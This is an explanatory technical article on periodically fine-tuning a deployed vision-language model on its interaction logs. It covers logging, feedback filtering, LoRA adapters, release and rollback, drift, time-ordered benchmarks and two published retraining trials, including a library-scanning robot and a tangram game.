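# Periodic fine-tuning of a deployed vision-language model on its interaction logs

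## What the update loop is and how it works

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its developer normally trains it once and then deploys it with fixed weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. But the things users photograph and ask about keep changing. One remedy is to store the model's exchanges with users in an interaction log and fine-tune the model whenever enough has accumulated. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a smaller, specific dataset, in this case the log. Periodic fine-tuning creates a loop in which the model answers, users react, some of their reactions become training data, and a new version of the model replaces the old one.

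In a hypothetical stockroom, workers photograph packages and ask a VLM assistant what is in them. The assistant answers 200 questions a day, and suppliers keep changing their packaging. One exchange in ten produces a usable confirmation or correction, which counts as an event. The log therefore gains 20 events a day and reaches a threshold of 1,000 events after 50 days. By then it holds 10,000 exchanges, of which 9,000 have no usable confirmation or correction.

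Early work on the loop mostly used text chatbots. The chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) estimated whether its partner was satisfied. It collected satisfied partners' replies to imitate, asked dissatisfied partners what it should have said, and was periodically retrained on both. Adding this data to 131,000 human-written examples raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 44.7% to 46.3%. When the team instead used the chatbot's own well-received replies as training targets, accuracy fell to 40.4%. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, fine-tuned an image-captioning model during live games with a human partner. In 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*,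 planned to train it on the collected conversations in large batches. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that human raters preferred the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x. *CLOVA* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant for images, assembled from separate visual tools. The assistant used human feedback to find the tool at fault, gathered new examples for that tool and trained a small add-on to its input, discarding any add-on that failed a check.

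### From a photograph to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model processes them together with the question and writes the answer.

The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A token is the unit in which a language model handles its input; in text, it is a word or part of one. Each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a single token may have to represent both a line of small print on a carton and the tape beside it. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL similarly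 uses a small two-layer network to merge each two-by-two block of features into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, the image vectors then sit in the language model's context like word vectors, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Qwen3-VL also feeds visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. In both designs, the model produces its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

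This computation does not change the weights. If a worker types that the new cartons hold 24 rolls, the remark can improve the next answer because it is now in the context, but a new conversation starts without it. Storing the correction permanently in the weights requires a separate training run. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents built on language models keep their weights fixed during use because repeated training runs are costly and complex.

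### Collecting the events

The loop starts with logging, and later steps cannot recover anything the log omits. The closest published example of the whole loop is *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), which deployed an 8-billion-parameter VLM in rounds with human partners. For each answer, it stored the context (the images and the conversation so far), the answer itself, the probability the model had assigned to it, and everything that followed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a smaller record for text conversations, containing only the history, the response and the next user message.

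In the stockroom, one event might hold a photograph of a white carton with a green stripe, the question of how many rolls of tape it contains, the model's answer of "12", the probability of 0.7 that the model assigned to that answer, and the worker's next message, that these cartons now hold 24. A sensible log also records the time and the model version, so that somebody can trace a bad update to its data. The recorded probability is useful because some training methods also learn from rejected answers, by making them less likely. Chen and colleagues weighted each rejected answer by its current probability divided by the recorded one, so that training did little more to suppress an answer the model had already stopped giving.

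The next step is to filter the interactions. Users seldom grade answers, but they do react to them, and a feedback decoder classifies each reaction as positive, negative or unclear. Chen and colleagues used the original VLM as the decoder. They gave it the text of the conversation without the pictures and asked whether the last remark was positive, neutral or negative feedback. This kind of decoder doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so if a worker wrongly approves "12", a wrong label enters the training set.

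Their simplest training method kept only the answers with a positive verdict. They also had to leave out the last answer of every interaction, because nothing followed it that could be used to judge it. In a stockroom, where a worker may read the answer and leave without replying, that rule could discard most of the log. Corrections are more useful there because they supply the right answer as well as the verdict, so the event above goes into training with "24" as its target. *GUITrans2Act* (2026) describes a similar loop for a VLM that explains what a user did between two phone screenshots. Its developers added high-confidence labels and manually corrected ones to the next training set, then used the retrained model to label the following batch.

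The trigger is the rule that starts an update. The stockroom's trigger is a count of 1,000 events. That number is a judgement call, since a lower threshold brings faster updates from less data. A company can also count something narrower. The auditing system in *Trace2Policy* (2026) starts a revision once five or more errors share a root cause, though it revises written rules rather than model weights. Other updates follow a schedule, as in *Look Before You Launch* (2026), where a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run (not a VLM) retrains every night. A fall in measured performance can trigger an update too. In *ExpReS-VLA* (2025), a robot-control model starts fine-tuning when its success rate over the last ten attempts drops below 0.8. That rule requires finding out quickly whether each attempt succeeded, which a robot lab can arrange more easily than a stockroom.

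### What the training run changes

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input together with the answer it should have given, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. With $v$ for the image, $x$ for the question, $y$ for the stored answer and $\theta$ for the weights, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(v,x,y)} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

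The inner sum runs over the tokens of one answer, and the outer sum runs over all events in the training set. If the model gives the token "24" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. At each step, training computes the direction in which the loss falls for every trainable weight and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The formula has no term for whether $y$ is true, so a mislabelled event affects the weights just as a correct one does, which is why the filter is so important.

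Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and every new version is as big as the old one. The usual way around this is low-rank adaptation, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W_0$ untouched and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the engineer picks. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that makes 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model starts as an exact copy of the original.

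The drawback is that the change to each matrix can have rank at most $r$. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful adaptations have low rank, and on the text models they tested, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters, it reduced the storage for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to a 35-megabyte adapter. A company running an update loop can therefore keep every version it has deployed.

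Fine-tuning a VLM with adapters also requires choosing which of its three parts get them. *General Hazard Detection* (2026), which trains a VLM to judge photographs against safety rules, made 21.3 million of 7.1 billion parameters trainable, with about 20 million in the language model, 1.2 million in the vision encoder and 0.1 million in the projector. Adapters distributed this way mostly teach the model how to interpret visual features it already extracts. They should work well for learning that a green stripe now means 24 rolls, but probably not for telling apart two labels that the encoder represents almost identically.

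### Test, release and retreat

Before the new version replaces the current one, it should pass an acceptance test on examples kept out of training. The stockroom needs two test sets: recent events, to check whether the model has learned the new packaging, and a fixed older set, to check whether it has lost anything. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a nightly loop on small text-only models and measured them on fixed tasks that they never learned from. Small test sets give imprecise results, however. If the stockroom holds back 100 of its 1,000 events and the model gets about 80% of them right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points could easily be chance.

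Releasing an updated model can be technically simple. In the nightly system of *Look Before You Launch*, each run writes a numbered file that cannot be altered, then updates the pointer that programs follow to find the current model. A more careful procedure starts with a canary, a trial in which the new version handles only part of the traffic. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which covers deployed machine-learning models in general, gives the new version 20% of traffic by default. If verdicts on its answers don't arrive in time, the trial counts as failed and the old model stays in use.

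That rule would cause delays in the stockroom. A fifth of the traffic is 40 questions a day, which yields about four usable verdicts, so collecting even 50 verdicts would take nearly two weeks.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version after the new one performs poorly. With LoRA, the original weights are easy to restore. Engineers can detach the adapter, or subtract $BA$ if it has been merged into the weight matrix. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues for restoring the whole configuration, including the data transformations and search indexes the model depends on. If the stockroom's engineers changed how the system crops photographs in the same week as the update, restoring only the weights would combine them with the new cropping, which nobody has tested together.

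### Two kinds of drift

Environment drift is change in the images, questions or correct answers that the model encounters in use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes several forms of it for text models. A new domain may appear, as when the stockroom starts to handle medicines. Familiar material may change gradually, as when one supplier after another moves to plainer boxes. Or a single fact may change, such as the number of rolls in a carton. These forms require different behaviour from an update. Under a gradual trend, the model should keep whatever still holds and ignore the noise, while a changed fact requires it to overwrite that fact and leave related ones alone. If a carton no longer holds 12 rolls, an update that preserves old knowledge too strongly will leave the model still answering "12".

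Model drift is unintended change in the model's own behaviour over successive updates. The fourth version of the stockroom assistant might read torn labels less accurately than the first, or no longer flag photographs that are too dark. A frozen model cannot drift in this sense, although its performance can still decline as its inputs change.

Two measurements help distinguish changes in the environment from changes in the model. The environment has changed if the original model does worse on this month's photographs than on last year's, and the model has changed if successive versions do worse and worse on the same old photographs. The second comparison is fair only if old questions whose correct answers are now different have been removed. The two kinds of change are harder to separate when the model's output alters its surroundings, for instance when workers relabel shelves based on its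 answers and then photograph the new labels.

### Restarting or continuing

After the second batch of 1,000 events, the stockroom's staff can either go back to the original model and train a fresh adapter on all 2,000 events, or train the current version further on the new 1,000. Restarting keeps each update from inheriting damage from the last one, but the training set grows with every round. Continuing keeps the runs short but carries any damage into the next version, so it is often combined with replay, which mixes stored older examples into the new data.

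Some projects start afresh each round, some continue from the last checkpoint, and some do both. Chen and colleagues started afresh for their simplest method, training each round on everything collected so far. For another method, which also learned from rejected answers, they continued from the last checkpoint because that had worked better in pilot runs. Kongsilp continued every night from the previous adapter and replayed the 150 most recent training examples. Experiments are needed to determine which design causes less forgetting.

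Restarting works less well when the environment changes, because a training set that includes every past event also includes outdated ones. For example, the logs might show several months of cartons with 12 rolls, then a few weeks of cartons with 24. If the old and new cartons look alike in photographs, the model learns the old count because more examples support it. Training on a moving window of recent data limits this problem. The nightly system in *Look Before You Launch* trains on only the last 30 days, but that gives it about 750,000 examples, while the stockroom would get 600.

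### Keeping corrections outside the weights

The stockroom could also leave the weights unchanged permanently and store each correction with its photograph. When a similar photograph comes in, it would retrieve the matching corrections and place them in the model's context. A correction can then take effect the same afternoon instead of up to 50 days later. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to robot control. When the model's uncertainty is high, the system requests a correction from an expert and adds it to a store that the model uses from then on.

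Information in an external store is also easier to remove than information in the weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a fact in the weights is hard to locate or delete and takes a lot of computation to update, and that most deployed agents therefore rely on external stores. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an external store adds computation to every query. Retrieval can also fail without an obvious error, by returning a case that resembles the current one but does not apply to it. In the robot-planning tests of *PhysMem* (2026), a frozen VLM with selective retrieval scored 53% on tasks of medium difficulty, the same as with no memory.

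In exchange, training offers some chance of generalising. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a lesson absorbed into the weights may carry over to cases beyond the one that produced it, but passing feedback and the model's own mistakes can become habits in the same way. The survey finds that practical systems increasingly combine the two methods. In the stockroom, a combined system would save the new count of rolls to the store at once and learn the broader skill of reading a new supplier's labels in the next update.

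## Benchmarks ordered by time: how models go stale and what updates restore

Whether a correction belongs in an external store or in the weights depends partly on what has changed in the world. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train a model on data up to one date and test it on later data. They measure how much accuracy a frozen model loses and how much an update restores. Most use web data or video streams rather than interaction logs, and some use models that classify or match images instead of generating answers.

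### How a time-ordered test works

Researchers date every example and split the data by month or year. They train one version of the model up to each period and test every version on every period. In the resulting square table, $E_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on period $j$ of the version trained up to period $i$. Falling scores on periods after $i$ show that the model is going stale, and falling scores on periods before $i$ show that updates have damaged older knowledge.

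Each update gets the same computing budget. Without that rule, the winner would usually be the most expensive method, which is to discard the old model and retrain from scratch on everything collected so far. That method still serves as a reference. The benefit of a cheaper update is then the share of the gap that it closes:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{updated}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{reference}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

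If the frozen model gets 60% of this year's questions right, the updated one 75% and the reference 80%, the update has recovered 15 of 20 points, so $R$ is 0.75.

### Yearly updates on web images

*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. CLIP doesn't write answers, but many VLMs use its image encoder. The team dated 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from 2014 to 2022 by the month a web crawl first found them.

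TiC-CLIP first compared existing models, testing OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data ended in 2020, against versions that other groups had trained on data up to 2022. On matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022, the older models did about 8% worse, and the gap was widest for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On sorting dated web images into standard object classes, they did only about 1% worse on average, though about 4% worse on motor vehicles. On photographs from Flickr, they did as well as the newer models. The older models were therefore only slightly worse on everyday objects, but much worse on things that had not existed before. The groups also used different training sets, so age may not explain the whole gap.

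The team's own training runs avoid that problem because every version uses the same data source and recipe. In one large setup with yearly updates from 2016 to 2022, a model that continued training on each year's new data ranked the right match first in 58.4% of cases from the current year, but in only 41.1% of cases from later years. The two averages cover different test years, so the 17-point difference is only a rough measure of ageing. Retraining from scratch every year reached 58.6% on the current year with about four times the computation, so continued training restored nearly all the accuracy on current material. On earlier years, continued training scored 52.6%, against 64.3% for retraining from scratch. Replaying all the older data during continued training raised its score to 62.1% with the same amount of computation.

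Garg and colleagues also found that models trained on web pairs filtered with an existing CLIP model did 6% better on fixed benchmarks but over 5% worse on the dated matching test. The filter apparently favoured older material. An update loop that uses its original model to decide which events to keep could likewise discard the unfamiliar cases that the update is for. Some of their models scored similarly on fixed benchmarks but differed by more than 6% on data from 2021 and 2022, so a stale model can pass an acceptance test that lacks recent examples.

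These were very large training runs. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) separates such infrequent, large updates from frequent, small ones, which change single facts by editing the model or a store it retrieves from. Specialised updates, which add a subject or a skill, fall between the two. An update on the stockroom's 1,000 events would be specialised, and the yearly web experiments provide little evidence of how well so few examples work.

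### New objects and events

Fine-tuning does much worse in tests on VLMs that answer questions. In *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 9,422 news events and entities that had appeared since 2024 and tested two VLMs from 2023 on them. One example is a Xiaomi car, which an outdated model attributed to Porsche. For each item, the model trained on one picture with a short written summary, then answered a question about a different picture. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words. Their benchmark, MMEVOKE, covers a single large update rather than a series.

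Without any update, the VLM LLaVA-v1.5 scored 4.9%. Training a LoRA adapter raised that to 15.2%, and training all the weights raised it to 18.0%. The model scored 40.7% when it instead received passages that a search system had retrieved using both the picture and the question. Even when given the correct passage, it scored only 56.1%. Full fine-tuning closed about a quarter of the gap between 4.9% and 56.1%, and retrieval closed 70%. Training closed even less of the gap for the other model, Qwen-VL-Chat, with full fine-tuning closing a tenth and LoRA less than 3%.

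The search method made a large difference. On news, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 37.3% with text search alone and 19.3% with image search alone. On new entities, it scored 9.5% with text and 31.8% with images. A search system for the stockroom would therefore need to compare photographs, since a worker's question about what is in "this box" contains almost nothing a text search can use.

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with stronger models. Its benchmark, LiveVQA, uses images from news, videos and scientific papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, recognised the subject of 27.0% of the news images without search, 25.0% with text search and 42.0% with a search tool that handled images. On harder news questions, which require facts beyond the picture, the image-capable tool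 raised its accuracy from 5.2% to 27.2%.

These low scores overstate the effect of age. The team removed questions that half of a small group of leading models could already answer, and had no comparable set of older images. GPT-4.1 identified only 0.4% of the images from scientific papers, but this would be hard even for papers in its training data. The improvement from image search is more informative because it is measured with the same model on the same questions.

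The team also trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-VL on the new material. Higher-rank adapters did 5.4% better on average on rephrased questions about items in the training set. The model learned more from short answers and multiple-choice questions than from answers with written-out reasoning. Training on the simple format also lowered its score on MMStar, a general test of visual ability, from 65.8% to 58.2%.

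Benchmark scores can rise after fine-tuning even if the model has not learned the new facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), which compares methods for text models, points out that supervised fine-tuning can also teach the expected answer format or a shortcut. A control run on unrelated facts in the same format would separate these effects from learning the facts.

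### Facts that change

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares teaching a model new facts with replacing facts it had already learned. The new facts concern entities added to Wikipedia between February and November 2025. For the replacements, a language model invented different answers to questions that two VLMs already answered correctly.

| Test and model | No update | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Retrieval | Correct text supplied |
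|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEVOKE, LLaVA-v1.5 | 4.9% | 15.2% | 18.0% | 40.7% | 56.1% |
| MMEVOKE, Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.8% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 32.8% | 49.0% |
| MMKU-Bench, new facts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2% | 11.2% | 18.2% | not tested | 79.4% |
| MMKU-Bench, changed facts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0%, by design | 31.5% | 38.4% | not tested | 69.4% |

Fine-tuning worked better on changed facts than on new ones, perhaps because the model had already learned about the object and only needed to learn a different answer. But the changed facts were mostly about plants and birds and the new ones mostly about celebrities, so subject matter may account for some of the difference.

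Fine-tuning also removed old answers more reliably than it taught new ones. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the outdated answer in 6.1% of cases and the new one in 38.4%. At least 55% of its answers therefore contained neither. In the stockroom example, the assistant would have stopped answering "12" but would often say something other than "24". An acceptance test that checks only for the old error would miss this.

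Models sometimes give outdated answers even when they have the newer fact. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports that models tested on *evolveQA*, a text benchmark built from time-stamped company and health reports, were 6% to 31% less accurate on facts that had changed. They often gave the old answer when they had to write one but picked the current answer from a list.

Knowledge editing tries to alter one fact through a small change to the weights or an attached memory, without a full training run. *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 VLMs on time-sensitive facts, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, averaged 63.07 out of 100. It also found that editing worked for single facts. Editing mostly failed at scale in MMKU-Bench, where the two editing methods gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the new answer in only 0.7% and 5.9% of cases.

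For a changed fact, then, a lookup is cheaper and more accurate than any of these training methods, provided that it finds the right entry and someone has corrected that entry. Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, reports a test on text models with 44 conversations in which a user stated a value and later replaced it. Deleting the line with the old value from the prompt worked for one turn, but the line returned on the next turn in 31 of the 44 cases. Retracting it in the stored state kept it out in all 44.

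### New appearance and the retraining of camera models

An object can also look different without changing. In the lighting test of *BayesTTA* (2025), CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.8% under standard lighting to 47.3% on overexposed images. A store of written facts offers little help here because the model has trouble recognising the object.

Video analytics has the longest record of retraining for this kind of change. Traffic and dashboard cameras often run small models on nearby servers, and a small model can learn only a limited range of scenes. Microsoft's *Don't let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models* reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 22% as the live video diverges from the training data. *Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that retrained such models on the same server that ran them. The system split the video into 200-second windows.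 In each window, a large, slow model labelled a sample of frames, and the small model trained on those labels.

Ekya's main contribution was a scheduler that decides which cameras most need retraining and how to divide the processor between training and live use. It reached 29% higher accuracy than a simpler scheduler, which needed four times the hardware to match it. That figure compares two ways of scheduling retraining, not retraining with a frozen model. In one test, a larger network trained only once nearly matched the accuracy of the small, continually retrained one, but ran 13 times slower.

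Later systems tried to make updates faster and less computationally demanding. Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2023) found in *RECL* that retraining consumed 70% to 90% of all computation. They used 71 hours of driving video and an update every 30 seconds. Their system kept a library of earlier models, picked the one that best suited the current scene, and trained it further. In their example of a car entering a tunnel, an ideal choice from the library restored accuracy in about 20 seconds, while retraining took about 80. This is also a lookup, but it retrieves model weights instead of a fact. The stockroom could do something similar with LoRA adapters if its lighting alternated between a few familiar conditions. *ECCO* (2025) reduced computation by training one shared model for cameras whose scenes were changing in similar ways.

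Drones and dashboard devices have much weaker processors than servers. *Remembrall* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ekya's median accuracy dropped by 60% when it was moved from a server processor to a small device, because retraining took up 84% of the processor's time. The Remembrall system kept a general base model in memory and briefly specialised a copy for each new scene. It cut retraining overhead by a factor of 2.8 to 10 and raised median accuracy by 18% to 45% over Ekya and RECL on 50 hours of video.

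The latest results cast doubt on whether these cameras need retraining at all. In *DIALER*, Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the small network with DINOv3-S, a compact vision model trained on about 1.7 billion images. With its weights frozen, DINOv3-S averaged 88.8% on four sets of driving images. It beat Ekya, RECL and two other retraining systems by up to 16% and used 47% to 89% less processor time. The retraining systems were updating an older, weaker network, so the comparison shows that a better model can help more than frequent updates to a poor one, but it doesn't show how much DINOv3-S itself would gain from updating.

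The high average also hid poor results on trucks. The frozen model recognised 98.4% of cars but only 53.8% of trucks, and it labelled 41% of trucks as cars. Ryu and colleagues raised truck recognition to 71.5% with small adapters, which they trained in advance on curated public images because live video contains too few rare objects. A stockroom log would have the same shortage of rare objects. If one product in 200 arrives in an unusual container, a batch of 1,000 events holds about five examples, and the staff would do better to photograph more of these containers than to wait for the next update.

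### Changes in how users ask

The new-event benchmarks provide little evidence about changes in users' wording, because language models wrote the benchmark questions. The closest evidence comes from text models. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that these models generalise best between neighbouring years, and that performance drops more when they are trained on past data and tested on future data than the reverse.

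In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested how well updates keep text models current. They trained the models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, with the same training budget for every month after the first. Models updated monthly with replay of older pages predicted held-out web text nearly as well as models retrained from scratch every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation. The right amount of replay depended on the subject. Old pages helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a stable programming library, but hurt on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a library that changes quickly.

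Giving every past month an equal share also becomes a problem as the history grows, because after 100 months only 1% of each update would be new text. Reserving half of each update for the current month avoids this. For a VLM, these results suggest replaying old examples of lasting skills, such as reading labels, and leaving out old questions about packaging that has changed. If workers adopt a new nickname for a product, a glossary entry in the store would probably be enough. A broader shift in how they phrase their questions is a better candidate for fine-tuning.

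### From dated web data to a user log

The training labels in these experiments are much cleaner than those in an interaction log. Three annotators reviewed the material for MMKU-Bench, and people checked LiveVQA's automatic steps and approved more than 97% of the results. The camera systems used labels from a stronger model. Those labels can be wrong, but they don't depend on whether a user replies. The stockroom has only its workers' remarks, some of them mistaken, so the recovery rates above are probably higher than a log of the same size would produce.

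Repetition could have the opposite effect. MMEVOKE presents thousands of unrelated facts with one summary each, while a stockroom may record dozens of corrections for the same carton, with photos from different angles and different wording. That gives fine-tuning more chances to connect the carton with the new answer.

Web collections also change gradually because they average over millions of sites, whereas a single supplier can replace every carton in a stockroom in a week. The camera streams are closer to a real deployment because they follow particular places in order. However, their models only had to sort objects into a short list of fixed categories, while a VLM in a stockroom also has to keep up with new products and new answers.

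## Trials in which a deployed vision-language model was retrained

Two published trials deployed a VLM in a real setting, then retrained it on data from the deployment. In one, a robot photographed library books, and the VLM's labels were checked against a catalogue. In the other, people played a picture game with a VLM, and their reactions served as labels. Accuracy rose by about 40 points in the library and 50 in the game, far more than fine-tuning achieved on the benchmarks of new events and objects.

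### A robot in a library

A full inventory of Stanford's East Asia Library takes five librarians about nine months, so it happens only once every 10 to 15 years. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) used Scanford, a robot arm on a wheeled base with a camera at its wrist, for part of the job. Scanford stopped in an aisle, photographed each shelf, then moved 30 centimetres and repeated the process. Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, then listed the title and call number of every book in each photograph. Most of the books were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and some had faded, damaged or partly hidden spines.

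The catalogue could not supply the labels by itself, because a listed book might be on loan, in use elsewhere or stored off site. Before labelling, the system looked up which books belonged in that part of the library and added the list to the VLM's prompt. It then compared the predicted titles and call numbers with the catalogue entries, character by character, and checked that neighbouring books followed the catalogue's order. A photograph entered the training set only if its labels scored above a threshold. A wrong title could still pass if it was on the list and fitted the order, and Grannen and colleagues gave no error rate for the labels that passed.

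If $D_t^{\text{raw}}$ stands for the photographs and labels from working session $t$, the update loop is

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \mathcal{D}_{t-1} \cup \text{Curate}(D_t^{\text{raw}}), \qquad M_t = \text{FineTune}(M_0, \mathcal{D}_t)$$

where $M_0$ is the original VLM and $M_t$ is the version that labels the next session's photographs. Training always restarts from $M_0$, so one version can harm the next only through wrong labels that get past the catalogue.

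The check kept 5,019 of 8,232 photographs, or 61%. The rule favours photographs that the VLM can already label well when given the list, and it excludes any spine that the VLM never reads correctly, so the discarded photographs probably included many of the hardest shelves. Training took one to seven hours on a single graphics processor, depending on how many photographs had accumulated.

Grannen and colleagues tested the retrained model on 71 hand-labelled photographs kept out of training. The original VLM identified the books in 23 of them (32.4%) and the retrained one in 51 (71.8%). Google's Gemini, with no training on the library, scored 43.7%.

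With so few test photographs, the scores are imprecise. If the photographs are independent of one another, the 95% margin of error on the final score is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.718 \times 0.282}{71}} \approx 0.105$$

or about 10 points either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 82%. The gain itself has a margin of about 15 points, and even its low end is an improvement of 24 points. But the 71 photographs show only 10 shelves. Photographs of one shelf share the same lighting and often some of the same books, because the robot moved only about half a picture's width between stops. In the extreme case where all photographs of a shelf succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 10 independent cases and the margin on the final score grows to 28 points. The real margin lies somewhere between 10 and 28.

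Most of the improvement came from roughly the first 1,352 photographs, which the robot collected in about an hour and a half. After that, accuracy levelled off. The test set was too small to show whether the other 3,700 photographs helped less or not at all, since a five-point gain would have meant getting only three or four more photographs right. Finding the point at which more data stops helping would require a larger test set.

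The retrained VLM also got better at reading text outside the library. Grannen and colleagues tested it on the hardest parts of two public image collections, where the writing is blurred, curved or partly hidden. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 46.6% on 644 English images and from 30.8% to 38.0% on 500 Chinese images. Both gains are larger than chance would explain. English gained three times as much as Chinese, which is odd because the books were mostly East Asian. One possible reason is that every training label included a call number in Latin letters and digits. Another is that the VLM learned to return only the text, in the format the test required, which would raise its score even if it read no better. A control run on clean, legible text would help separate these explanations.

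Scanford scanned 2,103 shelves over 10 four-hour days. People had to step in 26 times, 12 of them on a day when the shelves were unusually low. Librarians estimated that scanning the same shelves by hand would have taken 18.7 hours. That estimate leaves out the time needed to recheck the robot's labels, which matters because more than a quarter of the photographs contain an error.

### A picture game with human partners

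Most users' questions have no catalogue to check the answers against. Chen and colleagues instead took their labels from users' reactions, in a method called RESPECT. They paid 33 crowd workers to play a game with IDEFICS2-8B, a VLM released in 2024. The worker and the model saw the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that one person might call a bat and another the letter W. Only the worker knew which three to five were the targets. The worker described them in writing, and the model responded by selecting or deselecting shapes. The model won if it had selected exactly the targets within ten turns. There are 582 ways to choose three to five shapes out of ten, so a single random guess would almost never win.

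At first, IDEFICS2-8B played the game no better than random, even with examples in its prompt. The team therefore fine-tuned it on 90 successful turns from games between two people, plus some artificial turns in which the speaker asked it to undo a selection. This starting version won 31.4% of its games, and all later improvement came from training on its own games with people.

The prompt for the text-only feedback decoder described words such as "no" and "undo" as signs of a negative reaction. Praise and moving on to the next target both counted as positive. One version of the decoder classified reactions as positive or negative, and the other also had a neutral option. The last two exchanges gave it enough context, and a longer history seemed to make it perform worse.

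To check the decoder, Chen and colleagues had people judge about 1,000 turns per round. More than 90% of the answers that the decoder approved had drawn a positive or neutral reaction. Its more common error was marking a good answer as bad, for example when the speaker had moved on without comment. This happened in about 15% of its verdicts. The judges all agreed on whether the speaker was satisfied in 93% of cases, but they all agreed on exactly which shapes the VLM should have selected in only 65%. A reaction is evidently easier to interpret than the instruction before it, and the method depends on that difference.

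### Three ways to train on the reactions

Chen and colleagues compared three training methods. Filtered fine-tuning uses only the approved answers, with the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, also uses the rejected ones. It moves the weights in the direction

$$c \, R \; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the VLM's action and $x$ is everything it saw beforehand. The reward $R$ is 1 after a positive reaction, 0 after a neutral one and −0.1 after a negative one. An approved action therefore becomes more probable, and a rejected action becomes less probable at a tenth of the strength. The factor $c$ is 1 for approved actions, and for rejected ones it is the current probability divided by the recorded one.

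KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, raises the probability of desired answers and lowers that of undesired ones, compared with a reference copy of the model. It suits an interaction log because it needs only one verdict per answer. Many similar methods need somebody to compare two answers to the same question.

Combining three methods with two decoders gave six systems, which played in parallel on the same set of games, about 330 each per round. Chen and colleagues used each round's games first to evaluate the current version and then to train the next, so they never scored a version on games it had trained on. However, all the games drew on a pool of 912 tangrams, so each shape came up three or four times per system in every round. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what people call particular shapes. A stockroom assistant would similarly need to learn what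 people call its products.

| Training method and decoder | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers only, two verdicts | 31.4% | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Approved answers only, three verdicts | 31.4% | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% | – | – | – |
| REINFORCE, two verdicts | 31.4% | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% | – | – | – |
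| REINFORCE, three verdicts | 31.4% | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% | – | – | – |
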